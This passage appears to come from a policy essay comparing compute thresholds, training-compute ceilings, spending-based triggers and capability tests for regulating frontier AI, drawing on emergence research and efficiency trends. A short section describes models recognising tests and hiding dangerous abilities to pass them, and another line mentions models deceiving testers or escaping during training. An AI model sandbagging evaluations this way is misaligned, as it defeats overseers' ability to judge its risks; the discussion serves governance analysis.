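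Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down the large computer clusters and set a ceiling on the compute that anyone, including a military, could use to train a model. They would lower the ceiling over the years as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every AI chip sold and be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the rule. He considered exempting models trained only on problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption if it complicated matters. He did not give a starting figure for the ceiling, but it would presumably have been below the compute used to train GPT-4, since he wanted to close the clusters that already existed.

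In a forum discussion of the article, one critic replied that engineers learn from failures, so people who could not build large models would learn little about how they go wrong. This objection is strongest against a ceiling as low as Yudkowsky's, because a ceiling at GPT-4's level would still have let researchers study GPT-4.

### Why a ban on training needs a number in advance

A limit on compute lets the developer and the regulator see from the plan for a training run whether it is legal. If the limit is defined by capability and the tests come after training, they can discover a violation only once the model exists, when somebody may already have copied it. Late discovery is much less serious under a reporting rule, because a company that reports a run late can still give the government the information it wanted.

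*Coordinated Pausing* describes an alternative in which all frontier developers would pause certain work once an evaluation found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Outside testers had examined versions of GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2 and concluded that these versions lacked such capabilities, so the results would not have triggered a pause. Supporters of a ceiling wanted developers to stop before tests found such capabilities.

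A ceiling also requires more accurate counting than a reporting threshold, because a company that is unsure whether it has crossed the threshold can file a report anyway. Under a ceiling of 10^27 operations, a cautious developer whose true total might be 30% higher than its estimate would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10^26.

In *How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of his online essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist and FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre distinguished developments that governments should prohibit from those they should manage. He argued that good institutions can handle the grey areas in managing powerful models, but that a prohibition needs definitions that are as crisp as possible, especially if rival countries have to verify that the others are obeying it.

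### Dalrymple's two thresholds

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher who posts as "davidad", proposed rules with two training-compute thresholds. He wanted to reduce the risk of a "lab leak" during training, according to the post's title in the AI Alignment Forum's *Compute Governance* list. Above the lower "Frontier" threshold, official inspectors would have to supervise the training run. Above the higher "Horizon" threshold, nobody could train a model unless a supermajority of an international expert board accepted the safety case and every party to the agreement consented. The rules define both thresholds by the requirements they trigger and give no figures.

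The inspectors would not be allowed to have any past or present conflict of interest with the developer. They would test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points, using a fixed share of the run's compute, and could pause the run at any time, subject to appeal. Dalrymple thought tests after training were safe enough for models below the Frontier threshold, as long as the models had not yet had contact with people or vulnerable computer systems.

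His way of counting makes the thresholds harder to get around. A developer would have to count nearly all the computation since September 2021 that led to the model, including the training of any base model and of any model that generated training data. Two companies could not stay below a threshold by splitting the training between them.

Dalrymple also weighted operations by number format. For example, a 16-bit multiplication would count as 1.2 standard operations, an 8-bit multiplication as 1, and a 4-bit multiplication as 0.7. He called the weights negotiable and wanted to base them on experiments that varied only the format.

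Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. If someone discovered a way to get more out of the same compute, the expert board could vote to lower the thresholds quickly.

### Aguirre's caps on training and running speed

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) proposed capping both the total compute that goes into a model and the speed at which it runs. The paper is dated 17 November 2023, less than three weeks after the executive order, so it could not have influenced the order's threshold.

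Aguirre wrote the caps as "N yottaFLOP" and "M petaFLOP/s", where a yottaFLOP is 10^24 operations and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second. He left N and M open, but he argued for stopping near the level of GPT-4, which he put at about 10^25 operations, or N = 10. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second to process text as fast as a person. The estimate uses leaked figures. At 560 trillion operations per token and seven tokens per second, the model needs about 4 × 10^15 operations per second. The speed cap was meant to keep people involved, because nobody can meaningfully supervise a system that works far faster than they do.

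The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the cap. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above a hundredth of the cap, and large clusters of chips would need regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty. A new UN agency would agree on the limits with these countries and could enforce them by refusing clusters permission to run. Most computer owners wouldn't notice, since a top gaming card would need about a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations.

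By 2025 Aguirre had chosen figures, and they were much higher:

| | November 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training | Left open, with an argument for about 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Cap on running speed | Left open, with about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s as the current level | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Registration of training runs | From a hundredth of the cap | From 10^25 FLOP |
| Later changes by the international agency | Can raise the cap if this is safe | Can lower it for better algorithms, or raise it if this is safe |

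Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with roughly a thousand H100 chips, so the 2025 speed cap would allow one system to run on about 100,000 of them. In the essay's *Appendixes*, he counts compute much as Dalrymple did. If a developer uses a model trained with 8 × 10^26 operations to produce training data for a smaller model, then trains the smaller model with 3 × 10^26, the smaller model's total is at least 1.1 × 10^27, which exceeds the cap. Discarded trial models don't count.

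In 2025, the caps also had a narrower purpose, as a last defence against superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). For less extreme systems, Aguirre relied on licences, and on strict liability for models that combined high capability, generality and autonomy.

### How to choose the number

A government that sets a reporting threshold weighs paperwork against the chance of missing a dangerous model. If it sets a ceiling instead, a number that is too low would prevent useful models from being trained, while one that is too high might allow an irreversible loss of control. Supporters would have liked to place the ceiling just below the amount of compute at which control fails, but nobody knew that amount.

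Aguirre admitted this, writing that the real danger point might be the next generation of models or the one after it. He argued for stopping near GPT-4 because stopping would only get harder. More powerful systems would intensify the race, companies would feel pressure to use a model that had cost so much, and nobody could easily withdraw it once it had spread. He therefore based the figure on models that developers had already built, whose risks he thought governments could probably manage.

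This reasoning places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to exceed the ceiling. *Taking control* (2023) defends the same principle by comparing AI with other high-risk industries, where companies must demonstrate safety before they begin.

Aguirre also argued that people could get nearly all the benefits they wanted from AI under a low ceiling. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had used only about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Developers could use half of the permitted compute for general training and half for one specialism, or connect several models that communicate in language people can read. AlphaFold is good evidence for narrow scientific tools, but it provides little evidence about general assistants, which had improved greatly with more compute. Aguirre conceded that enough connected models might become superhuman together, though he expected such a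 system to be easier to manage than one giant model.

If a ceiling is set at the present level of training compute, the number depends on when it is proposed. In 2025 Aguirre justified a cap of 10^27 partly because no existing system had used that much. This was a hundred times the level at which he had wanted to stop in 2023, though he had not shown that models between the two levels were safe. He may have thought it impractical to ban models that companies had already trained.

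Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should select models for scrutiny, and that the results should inform the precautions. A ceiling skips the scrutiny and imposes the strictest possible rule, a ban, based on a crude measure. Whether this is reasonable depends mostly on how much one trusts the tests. If they reliably reveal danger while the developer can still contain the model, a ceiling blocks harmless models for no good reason. If a model could deceive its testers or escape during training, a crude limit set beforehand may be the only kind that works.

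### Better algorithms

The main objection to a fixed ceiling is that it limits capability less as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold each year. If that rate held for the most capable models, then after five years a run of about 10^25 operations would match what a run of 10^27 achieved at the start. He acknowledges that a compute limit would then not be useful for very long.

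A ceiling might speed up algorithmic progress, because companies couldn't improve their models by using more compute. In 2023 Aguirre presented this as an advantage, since companies could keep improving models below the cap instead of building bigger ones. But those improvements would defeat a cap meant to limit capability.

Yudkowsky, Dalrymple and Aguirre replied that governments could lower the limit. To do so, governments would have to learn of each discovery in time, and a company with a better method would have a reason to keep it secret. A falling ceiling would also restrict more and more people. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 10^13 over the thirty years that Yudkowsky thought safety research might need, and a gaming card can perform that many operations in under a tenth of a second. Algorithms are unlikely to improve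 that fast for thirty years, particularly if nobody may run large experiments, but even at 1.4-fold a year the limit would fall to roughly what one such card can do in two weeks.

Faster chips make enforcement harder still, because a forbidden training run needs fewer of them and is easier to hide. Aguirre accepted that compute might eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure and that governments would then need rules based on risk or capability. He thought the caps were still worth having because they would gain time and create registries and inspection systems that governments could use for later rules.

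## The case against a separate category for the largest models

Thresholds, capability tests, comparisons with rivals and ceilings all single out certain models for special treatment. Some critics thought the law should instead regulate what people do with AI. Others accepted that some models need extra scrutiny but doubted that measuring training compute would identify them. Several of the fullest statements of these objections date from 2024 or later.

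### Harm depends on use

Anderljung and colleagues, who supported a separate category, acknowledged that the harm a model does may depend almost entirely on a context that nobody can see while developing it. In their example, a model that writes good advertising copy is useful to a company but dangerous in the hands of a propagandist. Critics concluded that the law should depend on the context in which a model is used. A small program that unfairly rejects job applicants does more harm than a huge model that drafts emails, yet a compute threshold would cover only the huge model. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) similarly argues that there is no single thing called "AI", and that a chatbot for children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices.

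To counter deliberate misuse, some critics proposed protecting the likely targets. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, call this "defending attack surfaces". The government would list the ways someone could do harm with AI and strengthen the defences against each. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their customers, because biological materials may be much easier to control than access to AI. Software companies could use automated tools to find and fix flaws before releasing a product. These defences work whatever the size of the attacker's model, even if the attacker has stolen it.

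Supporters of a separate category gave two replies. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that rules for sectors such as energy or policing bind the organisations in those sectors but not criminals or hostile governments. A model may also have abilities that its developer never noticed, so officials can't be sure which targets to defend.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that rules on use can also be more burdensome than they sound. Its example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. On the paper's reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might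 have rejected that reading, but a law without a category for large models can still place duties on many people.

The two approaches are compatible. Anderljung and colleagues wanted frontier rules to be one part of a wider policy and wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. Much of the remaining dispute was about which problems would get officials' attention.

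### What the word "frontier" draws attention to

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part in the Bletchley summit, complained that the British government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". Brigitte Nerlich quotes the remark in *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023). The summit's scope excluded general-purpose models less advanced than those at the frontier.

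Critics feared that the label "frontier AI" would make dangers that did not yet exist seem the most serious. Biased decisions, faked images and invasions of privacy were already hurting people, and many of the systems responsible were far from the frontier. In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) urges readers to reject the term. Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objects to the metaphor because talk of a frontier was used to justify land grabs and exploitation in American history, and the same could happen with AI. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, treat the growing influence of claims about superhuman AI as part of a wave of hype.

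LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey by a legal research institute, argues that terms and metaphors influence both what policymakers work on and how well they can enforce the resulting rules. It is harder to show that the term "frontier" drew effort away from present harms. Governments were short of technical staff, so time spent on one problem could easily have left less for another. But the criticism fits the Bletchley summit better than the American executive order, which also dealt with privacy and discrimination and did not mention existential risk, as Narayanan and colleagues noted with approval.

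An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute defends looking ahead, but only to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present technology and society. That would leave room for work on a model slightly more capable than today's, but less for detailed rules about superintelligence.

### Whom the line protects

Leading AI companies helped write the proposals for their own regulation. Of the 24 authors listed on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, eight worked at or were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research group, and a ninth had contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

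Critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own benefit. A rule could protect the leading companies in two ways. First, tests and paperwork costing $5 million a year would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget but 10% of a challenger's $50 million budget. Second, a threshold above every existing model would let the leaders keep selling their current products while requiring anyone who wants to overtake them to get approval.

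The list of authors shows that the companies had influence and an interest in the outcome, but not that they wanted to keep competitors out. The companies would have been the first to fall under the rules. The first way of protecting the leaders also works only if challengers have to comply, and a high threshold exempts those below it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared in autumn 2024, uses this point to argue that a threshold helps start-ups. Without one, a government worried about dangerous capabilities would have to require tests of every new model, and only large companies could afford them. With one, only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to comply. Lebron (2023), in *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order (from my email)*, had already suggested that the order's threshold would encourage OpenAI's competitors,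 because anyone building a model below it would now compete on more equal terms.

How long a compute threshold spares small developers depends on whether the threshold changes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will have passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will have passed 10^25. One company may train several of these models, but the number of developers above a fixed threshold would probably rise too. Transformer therefore assumes a threshold that slowly rises, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested one that falls as algorithms improve. Transformer mentions this conflict in a note but does not resolve it.

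### The day after the executive order

Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani published their response to the order the next day. Bommasani was the first author of the Stanford report that had introduced the term "foundation model". Their main concern was whether developers could still release models openly, and on balance they thought the order was good news.

They thought it unlikely that a compute threshold, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could effectively predict how risky an individual model would be. But they thought the reports as a whole could help the government understand the risks better. If ten companies report their large training runs and safety tests, officials can see which abilities are spreading and which safeguards keep failing, even if they couldn't tell from the threshold which of the ten models would cause trouble.

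Narayanan and colleagues opposed licensing. As the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls, more people can train a model that reaches it, so they expected that enforcing licences would require "increasingly draconian global surveillance". They also worried that the register of large training runs might become a first step towards licensing.

They also expected developers to react if reporting became a burden. Some might keep their models just below the threshold, which would split the field into very large models and a second tier built to avoid the rules. Lebron hoped the threshold would revive research into training with less data. Narayanan and colleagues thought this effect would be small, since efficient training already saves developers a lot of money. They also pointed out that nobody would have to register a cheaply fine-tuned version of an open model.

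### Hooker's critique

Hooker (2024) gives the most detailed technical case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker had also been listed as an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, but this had not committed her to its claims.

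Part of her evidence is that small models have improved quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best score for models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. But these comparisons are based on parameter counts, so they are weaker evidence against a threshold on training compute.

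Her other examples apply directly to compute. Two models may use the same number of operations even though only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can connect a finished model to a search engine, or let users feed it whole books of specialised biology, with little or no extra training. Many products also pass a request through several models in turn. Each may be weak alone, and the laws did not specify whether to add up their compute. Hooker concludes that risk depends on the whole system and its surroundings, a view close to that of the critics who wanted to regulate use.

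A single threshold also treats different kinds of model unequally. A model that serves many languages needs more compute to do equally well in each, so a threshold may penalise developers who try to serve more of the world. Models trained on biological data need much less compute, and the executive order gave them a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Hooker notes that at least one such model had already used six times as much without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

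She shares the concern about present harms. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these problems appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. When she wrote, no model in use met the order's threshold of 10^26. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that draws on her essay, warns that thresholds could divert people working on safety from near-term risks. Cohere sells language models, so it too had a commercial interest in where governments set the threshold.

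Hooker still supported special scrutiny for some models, and proposed ranking each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examining the top 5–10%. The threshold would then adjust automatically, as the EU's poverty line does because it is set at 60% of median income. Regulators could rank biological models separately from general ones, and new safety institutes would gain experience by examining some models every year.

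A percentile cutoff fixes the share of models that officials examine, but not the number. If developers report 400 models, the top 5% is 20 models. If they report another 400 trivial models, it rises to 40, although nothing has become more dangerous. A developer also couldn't know before training where its model would rank.

Hooker complained that no government had justified its choice of 10^26 or 10^25. Transformer's rationale for choosing a number is to place the threshold between the current generation of models and the next, so that the new ones can be tested and the threshold raised if they prove harmless. LawAI, in comments on a draft report about AI policy in California, concedes that models seldom change in kind when they cross a particular number, but adds that governments set such thresholds in every other field and that they help keep rules narrow. These replies justify having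 a threshold and revising it often, but they don't show that either figure was right. Heim and Koessler describe compute thresholds as "one tool among many" and consider it misguided to debate whether capability thresholds are better, because the two can work together.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of the criticism of compute but still want special rules for the most advanced AI, applied to companies. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on research and development of models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about a human level or above. The dollar figure is only an illustration.

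The choice of a trigger based on spending was partly a response to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, and it could beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a threshold on training compute would probably have missed it. A rule based on spending would cover everything its developer does.

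Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. A bank's product can become risky overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank. Similarly, the safety of an AI service depends on whether its developer keeps watching for new attacks, protects its secrets and checks its staff. Regulators can approve each drug separately, by contrast, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it.

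The trigger also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, officials have to decide whether a fine-tuned version of an old one qualifies. Under the Carnegie proposal, a covered company might instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found in its systems. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially, whatever it called the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, and mention options from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

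A company could try to evade the definition by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. A vaguer part of the definition requires someone to decide which research aims at a "wide range" of tasks, a phrase that had already troubled Anderljung and colleagues.

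The spending figure would also exempt some very large models. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^27 would cost $700 million. A new company could train such a model and stay outside the rules if its other research cost less than $300 million that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a combined trigger that would close this gap by covering any company that either spends enough or has trained a model above a compute threshold.

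Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned about dangerous abilities spreading to many smaller developers. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer. They most firmly support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, much as Narayanan and colleagues had recommended in 2023.

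## Whether dangerous models could be identified before training

Much of the disagreement over where to draw the line depends on whether developers can predict a model's abilities from the plan for its training run. If they can, a law could name the dangerous abilities and still apply before training begins. Otherwise, a rule that applies before training would need a proxy such as compute, which would be useful only to the extent that it tracks danger.

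By 2023 researchers could very accurately forecast a model's loss (its average error), but a regulator wants to know whether the model will have particular abilities, such as planning a chemical synthesis or breaking into a computer.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected published results from several families of language models, including GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The models in a family differ in size but have similar designs. For each task, Wei and colleagues plotted the models' scores against their training compute. They called an ability emergent if the smaller models lacked it and the larger ones had it. When an ability is emergent, the graph shows scores staying close to the level of random guessing over a long range of compute, then climbing steeply.

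The amount of compute at which this happened varied enormously:

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining from written-out working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning in word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Beating chance on exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
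| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last figure is about 28,000 times the first. Experts had also misjudged the task in the last row. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but was trained with about eight times as much compute, later succeeded at the task.

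Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability needs a particular amount of compute. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model scored close to chance, a mid-sized PaLM model did better despite being trained with less compute than either, possibly because of better data. One team found that training a model to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion.

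Some abilities went unnoticed even after training. In 2022, researchers found that GPT-3, released in 2020, reasoned much better if the user asked it to think step by step. Tests at the time of release would have missed this unless the testers had happened to try that phrase.

### Whether the scoring created the jumps

In April 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose that a model has a chance p of getting each token of an answer right, and that it scores a point only if all L tokens are right. If the errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is only an approximation, then

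accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, its accuracy on the whole answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59% as p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. This looks like a sudden gain, but the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Short tests exaggerate the effect. A small model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to have no ability.

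Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. In one, they had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they scored the same outputs by counting wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the original scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance.

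They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their examples. At most five of its 39 main scoring methods showed possible jumps. Over 92% of the jumps Wei had listed by hand came from two methods, one that required an exact match and one that gave a mark only if the model ranked the correct option first. On several tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped, the jump disappeared when they instead scored the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

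Finally, they produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by counting an image as correctly reproduced only if the error was below a cutoff.

The image experiment shows that a scoring method can create a jump, but not that scoring methods caused the published jumps. The GPT-3 experiment is more direct evidence, though it covers only two kinds of arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues could not run PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, and they wrote that language models might still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went well beyond what his experiments showed when he said of human-level general AI, in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that "we should be able to see it coming".

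Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still discusses whether emergent abilities exist, and describes them as hard to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models. It covers papers found by searching for the phrase "emergent abilities", which probably favoured researchers who believe such abilities exist.

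### Explaining a jump and forecasting one

Whether anyone could have forecast a jump matters more to a regulator than whether the jump is real. Wei and colleagues had already checked six of their tasks and found that models gave the right answers more probability well before scores rose. This did not let the researchers predict when the scores would rise.

In Appendix B of *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues gave two replies to Schaeffer. The first was that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people care whether a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to avoiding the crash. The second was that although a smoother measure might make the result predictable, researchers often don't know in advance which one to use. For a wrong answer to a maths problem, for example, they could measure how far the number is from the right one or how many steps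 were wrong, and the two measures would lead to different forecasts.

Both arguments apply to weapons. If a synthesis has ten steps that must all work, and a model's advice on each step is right 70% of the time, the formula above gives the whole procedure about a 3% chance of success. With a larger model that is right 90% of the time, the chance is about 35%. The chance of success rises about twelvefold, although the advice on each step improves only moderately. A developer could have predicted this increase by measuring the steps separately on smaller models, but testing only complete procedures would have revealed almost nothing until the larger model was finished.

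Even smooth progress can surprise people. Anderljung and colleagues cite a review that found models had improved on benchmarks significantly faster than forecasters expected. Gopher and Chinchilla, for instance, scored higher than predicted on the 57-subject exam.

### Why the evidence suited both compute and capability

People who preferred a compute threshold could point to the jumps in particular abilities as a reason not to rely on forecasts of them. But overall ability rose with compute, so it made sense to look for unexpected abilities in the largest training runs.

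Supporters of a capability-based definition could cite the same graphs. Different abilities appeared at very different amounts of compute, and the same ability sometimes appeared at different amounts in different model families. LaMDA, for example, needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do similar arithmetic. No single compute threshold could therefore separate models with a given ability from models without it, and only testing could show what a particular model could do.

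Schaeffer's findings made large models less mysterious, which may have helped opponents of special rules, but they also supported the capability view. If abilities improve predictably under the right measure, a regulator could require a forecast for each dangerous ability before approving a training run, and would have less need for compute as a stand-in. Wei's findings were harder to square with that view because they suggested that such forecasts would fail, but they didn't support any particular compute threshold either.

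All these studies measured ordinary skills such as arithmetic and exam questions. They did not test whether dangerous abilities follow the same pattern.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts

Later work has tested two assumptions behind a fixed threshold. One is that the compute needed for a given ability falls slowly enough for officials to keep up. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast it falls in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the study.

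A benchmark usually becomes too easy within a year or two, so researchers struggle to compare old models with new ones. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model a single capability number, C, on a common scale. They then assumed that

C = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta that had each used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

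e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Ho and colleagues call the result highly uncertain. The three families gave factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range ran from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. They were suspicious of the factor of 20 but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed, but could not check, that better methods help large and small training runs equally.

The table shows what different rates would do to a threshold of 10^26 operations over three years, roughly the time since the executive order:

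| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Fall over three years | Compute that now matches 10^26 three years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None, the low end for Ho and colleagues | None | 10^26 |
| 2.5-fold, about the older estimates | 16-fold | 6 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold, as a round figure | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 50-fold, their high end | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10^20 |

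If the training compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after three years a developer could match a model that would have crossed the threshold in 2023 while using a twenty-seventh of the threshold compute. If it fell sixfold a year, the matching model would need only about one and a half times GPT-3's compute. These estimates should be treated with caution, because benchmark scores also depend on how much compute a model uses while answering, which the training total doesn't include. Uncertainty about the rate is also a problem for a threshold that falls by formula. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 2.5 × 10^25 at a fourfold rate and to 5 × 10^24 at a twentyfold rate.

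The study also shows that a model's overall ability is an imperfect guide to its particular abilities. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability numbers explained, on average, about 81% of the variation in models' results. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its number on a programming benchmark, and several Claude models did worse on one that uses images. The researchers had already used these scores to calculate the numbers, so forecasting an untrained model's abilities would be harder.

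### A better model with less training compute

The other assumption is that the most capable models will be those trained with the most compute. Until 2025, each new GPT model used far more compute than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training to continue the trend, ten times the executive order's threshold.

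According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published either figure, and Epoch gives no estimate that would show whether either one exceeds 10^26.

Epoch attributes this to OpenAI having found a better use for the compute. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much on pre-training as on later training. From about September 2024, new methods of teaching models to reason made the later stage much more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer who once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could get the same performance after cutting pre-training to $20 million. Epoch thinks that OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but that this would have taken too much time while competitors were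 catching up.

Ho and colleagues scored GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on their scale and GPT-5, at its strongest setting, at 2.65. With their average value of k, a developer using unchanged methods would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to achieve that gain. Part of the gain probably comes from letting GPT-5 reason for longer before it answers.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. If GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, these models each used less than 6.3 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them, while a threshold of 10^25 could have covered them. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its rivals.

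This counts against ranking models by compute and against a threshold as high as 10^26. It counts less against Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter, because a lower threshold could still have separated the leading developers from nearly everyone else. Epoch also expected the change to be temporary. Developers were expanding the later stage of training so fast that it would soon make up a large share of total training compute, and Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

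The compute for one training run can also fall while a developer's total compute use grows. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. A rule based on a developer's spending, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, would have captured this growth.

### When a model behaves differently in a test

Capability tests avoid these problems only if the model performs as well as it can during the test. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that models sometimes behave differently in testing and in use, and they worried that a dangerous behaviour might first appear after release. The problem is worse if a model can recognise a test, perhaps because the questions are tidier or more artificial than real requests. It could then refuse a task or do it badly during the test, but do it well for a user.

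Suppose that one in ten new models is dangerous, and that a test detects 90% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that would have been caught recognise the test and hide their ability, the test detects only 45%. A model that passes then has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, not far below the 10% chance before testing.

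A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. It can't lower its training compute this way, but a compute threshold does not solve the problem if officials then rely on tests the model can recognise. The voluntary government tests set up under the June 2026 order would have this weakness even if the questions were secret, because a model may recognise a test it has never seen.

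### Findings that would favour each approach

Developers could test the capability view directly by recording, before training, the score they expect on each evaluation for dangerous abilities. Outsiders would then compare these forecasts with the results. If the forecasts stayed accurate across many models, including ones trained with new methods, regulators could base pre-training rules on capability. Accurate forecasts of loss or average benchmark scores would not be enough to support such rules.

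Supporters of a fixed threshold need evidence about the models below it. Officials could test a sample of these models every year, especially those just under the threshold and small models from leading developers. If almost none could give a novice real help with a weapon, exempting them would be justified. If several could, then either the threshold was too high or compute no longer worked as a filter.

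A relative definition would look better if dangerous abilities kept appearing first in the leading models and defences usually improved before weaker developers caught up.

The case for a ceiling on training compute would be much stronger if a model gained a dangerous ability between two tests during training, or if testers learned that a model had deliberately hidden one. If skilled users with ordinary tools could do as much harm with small models as with the largest, protecting likely targets and regulating use would make more sense than a ceiling.

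## Where the proposed numbers came from

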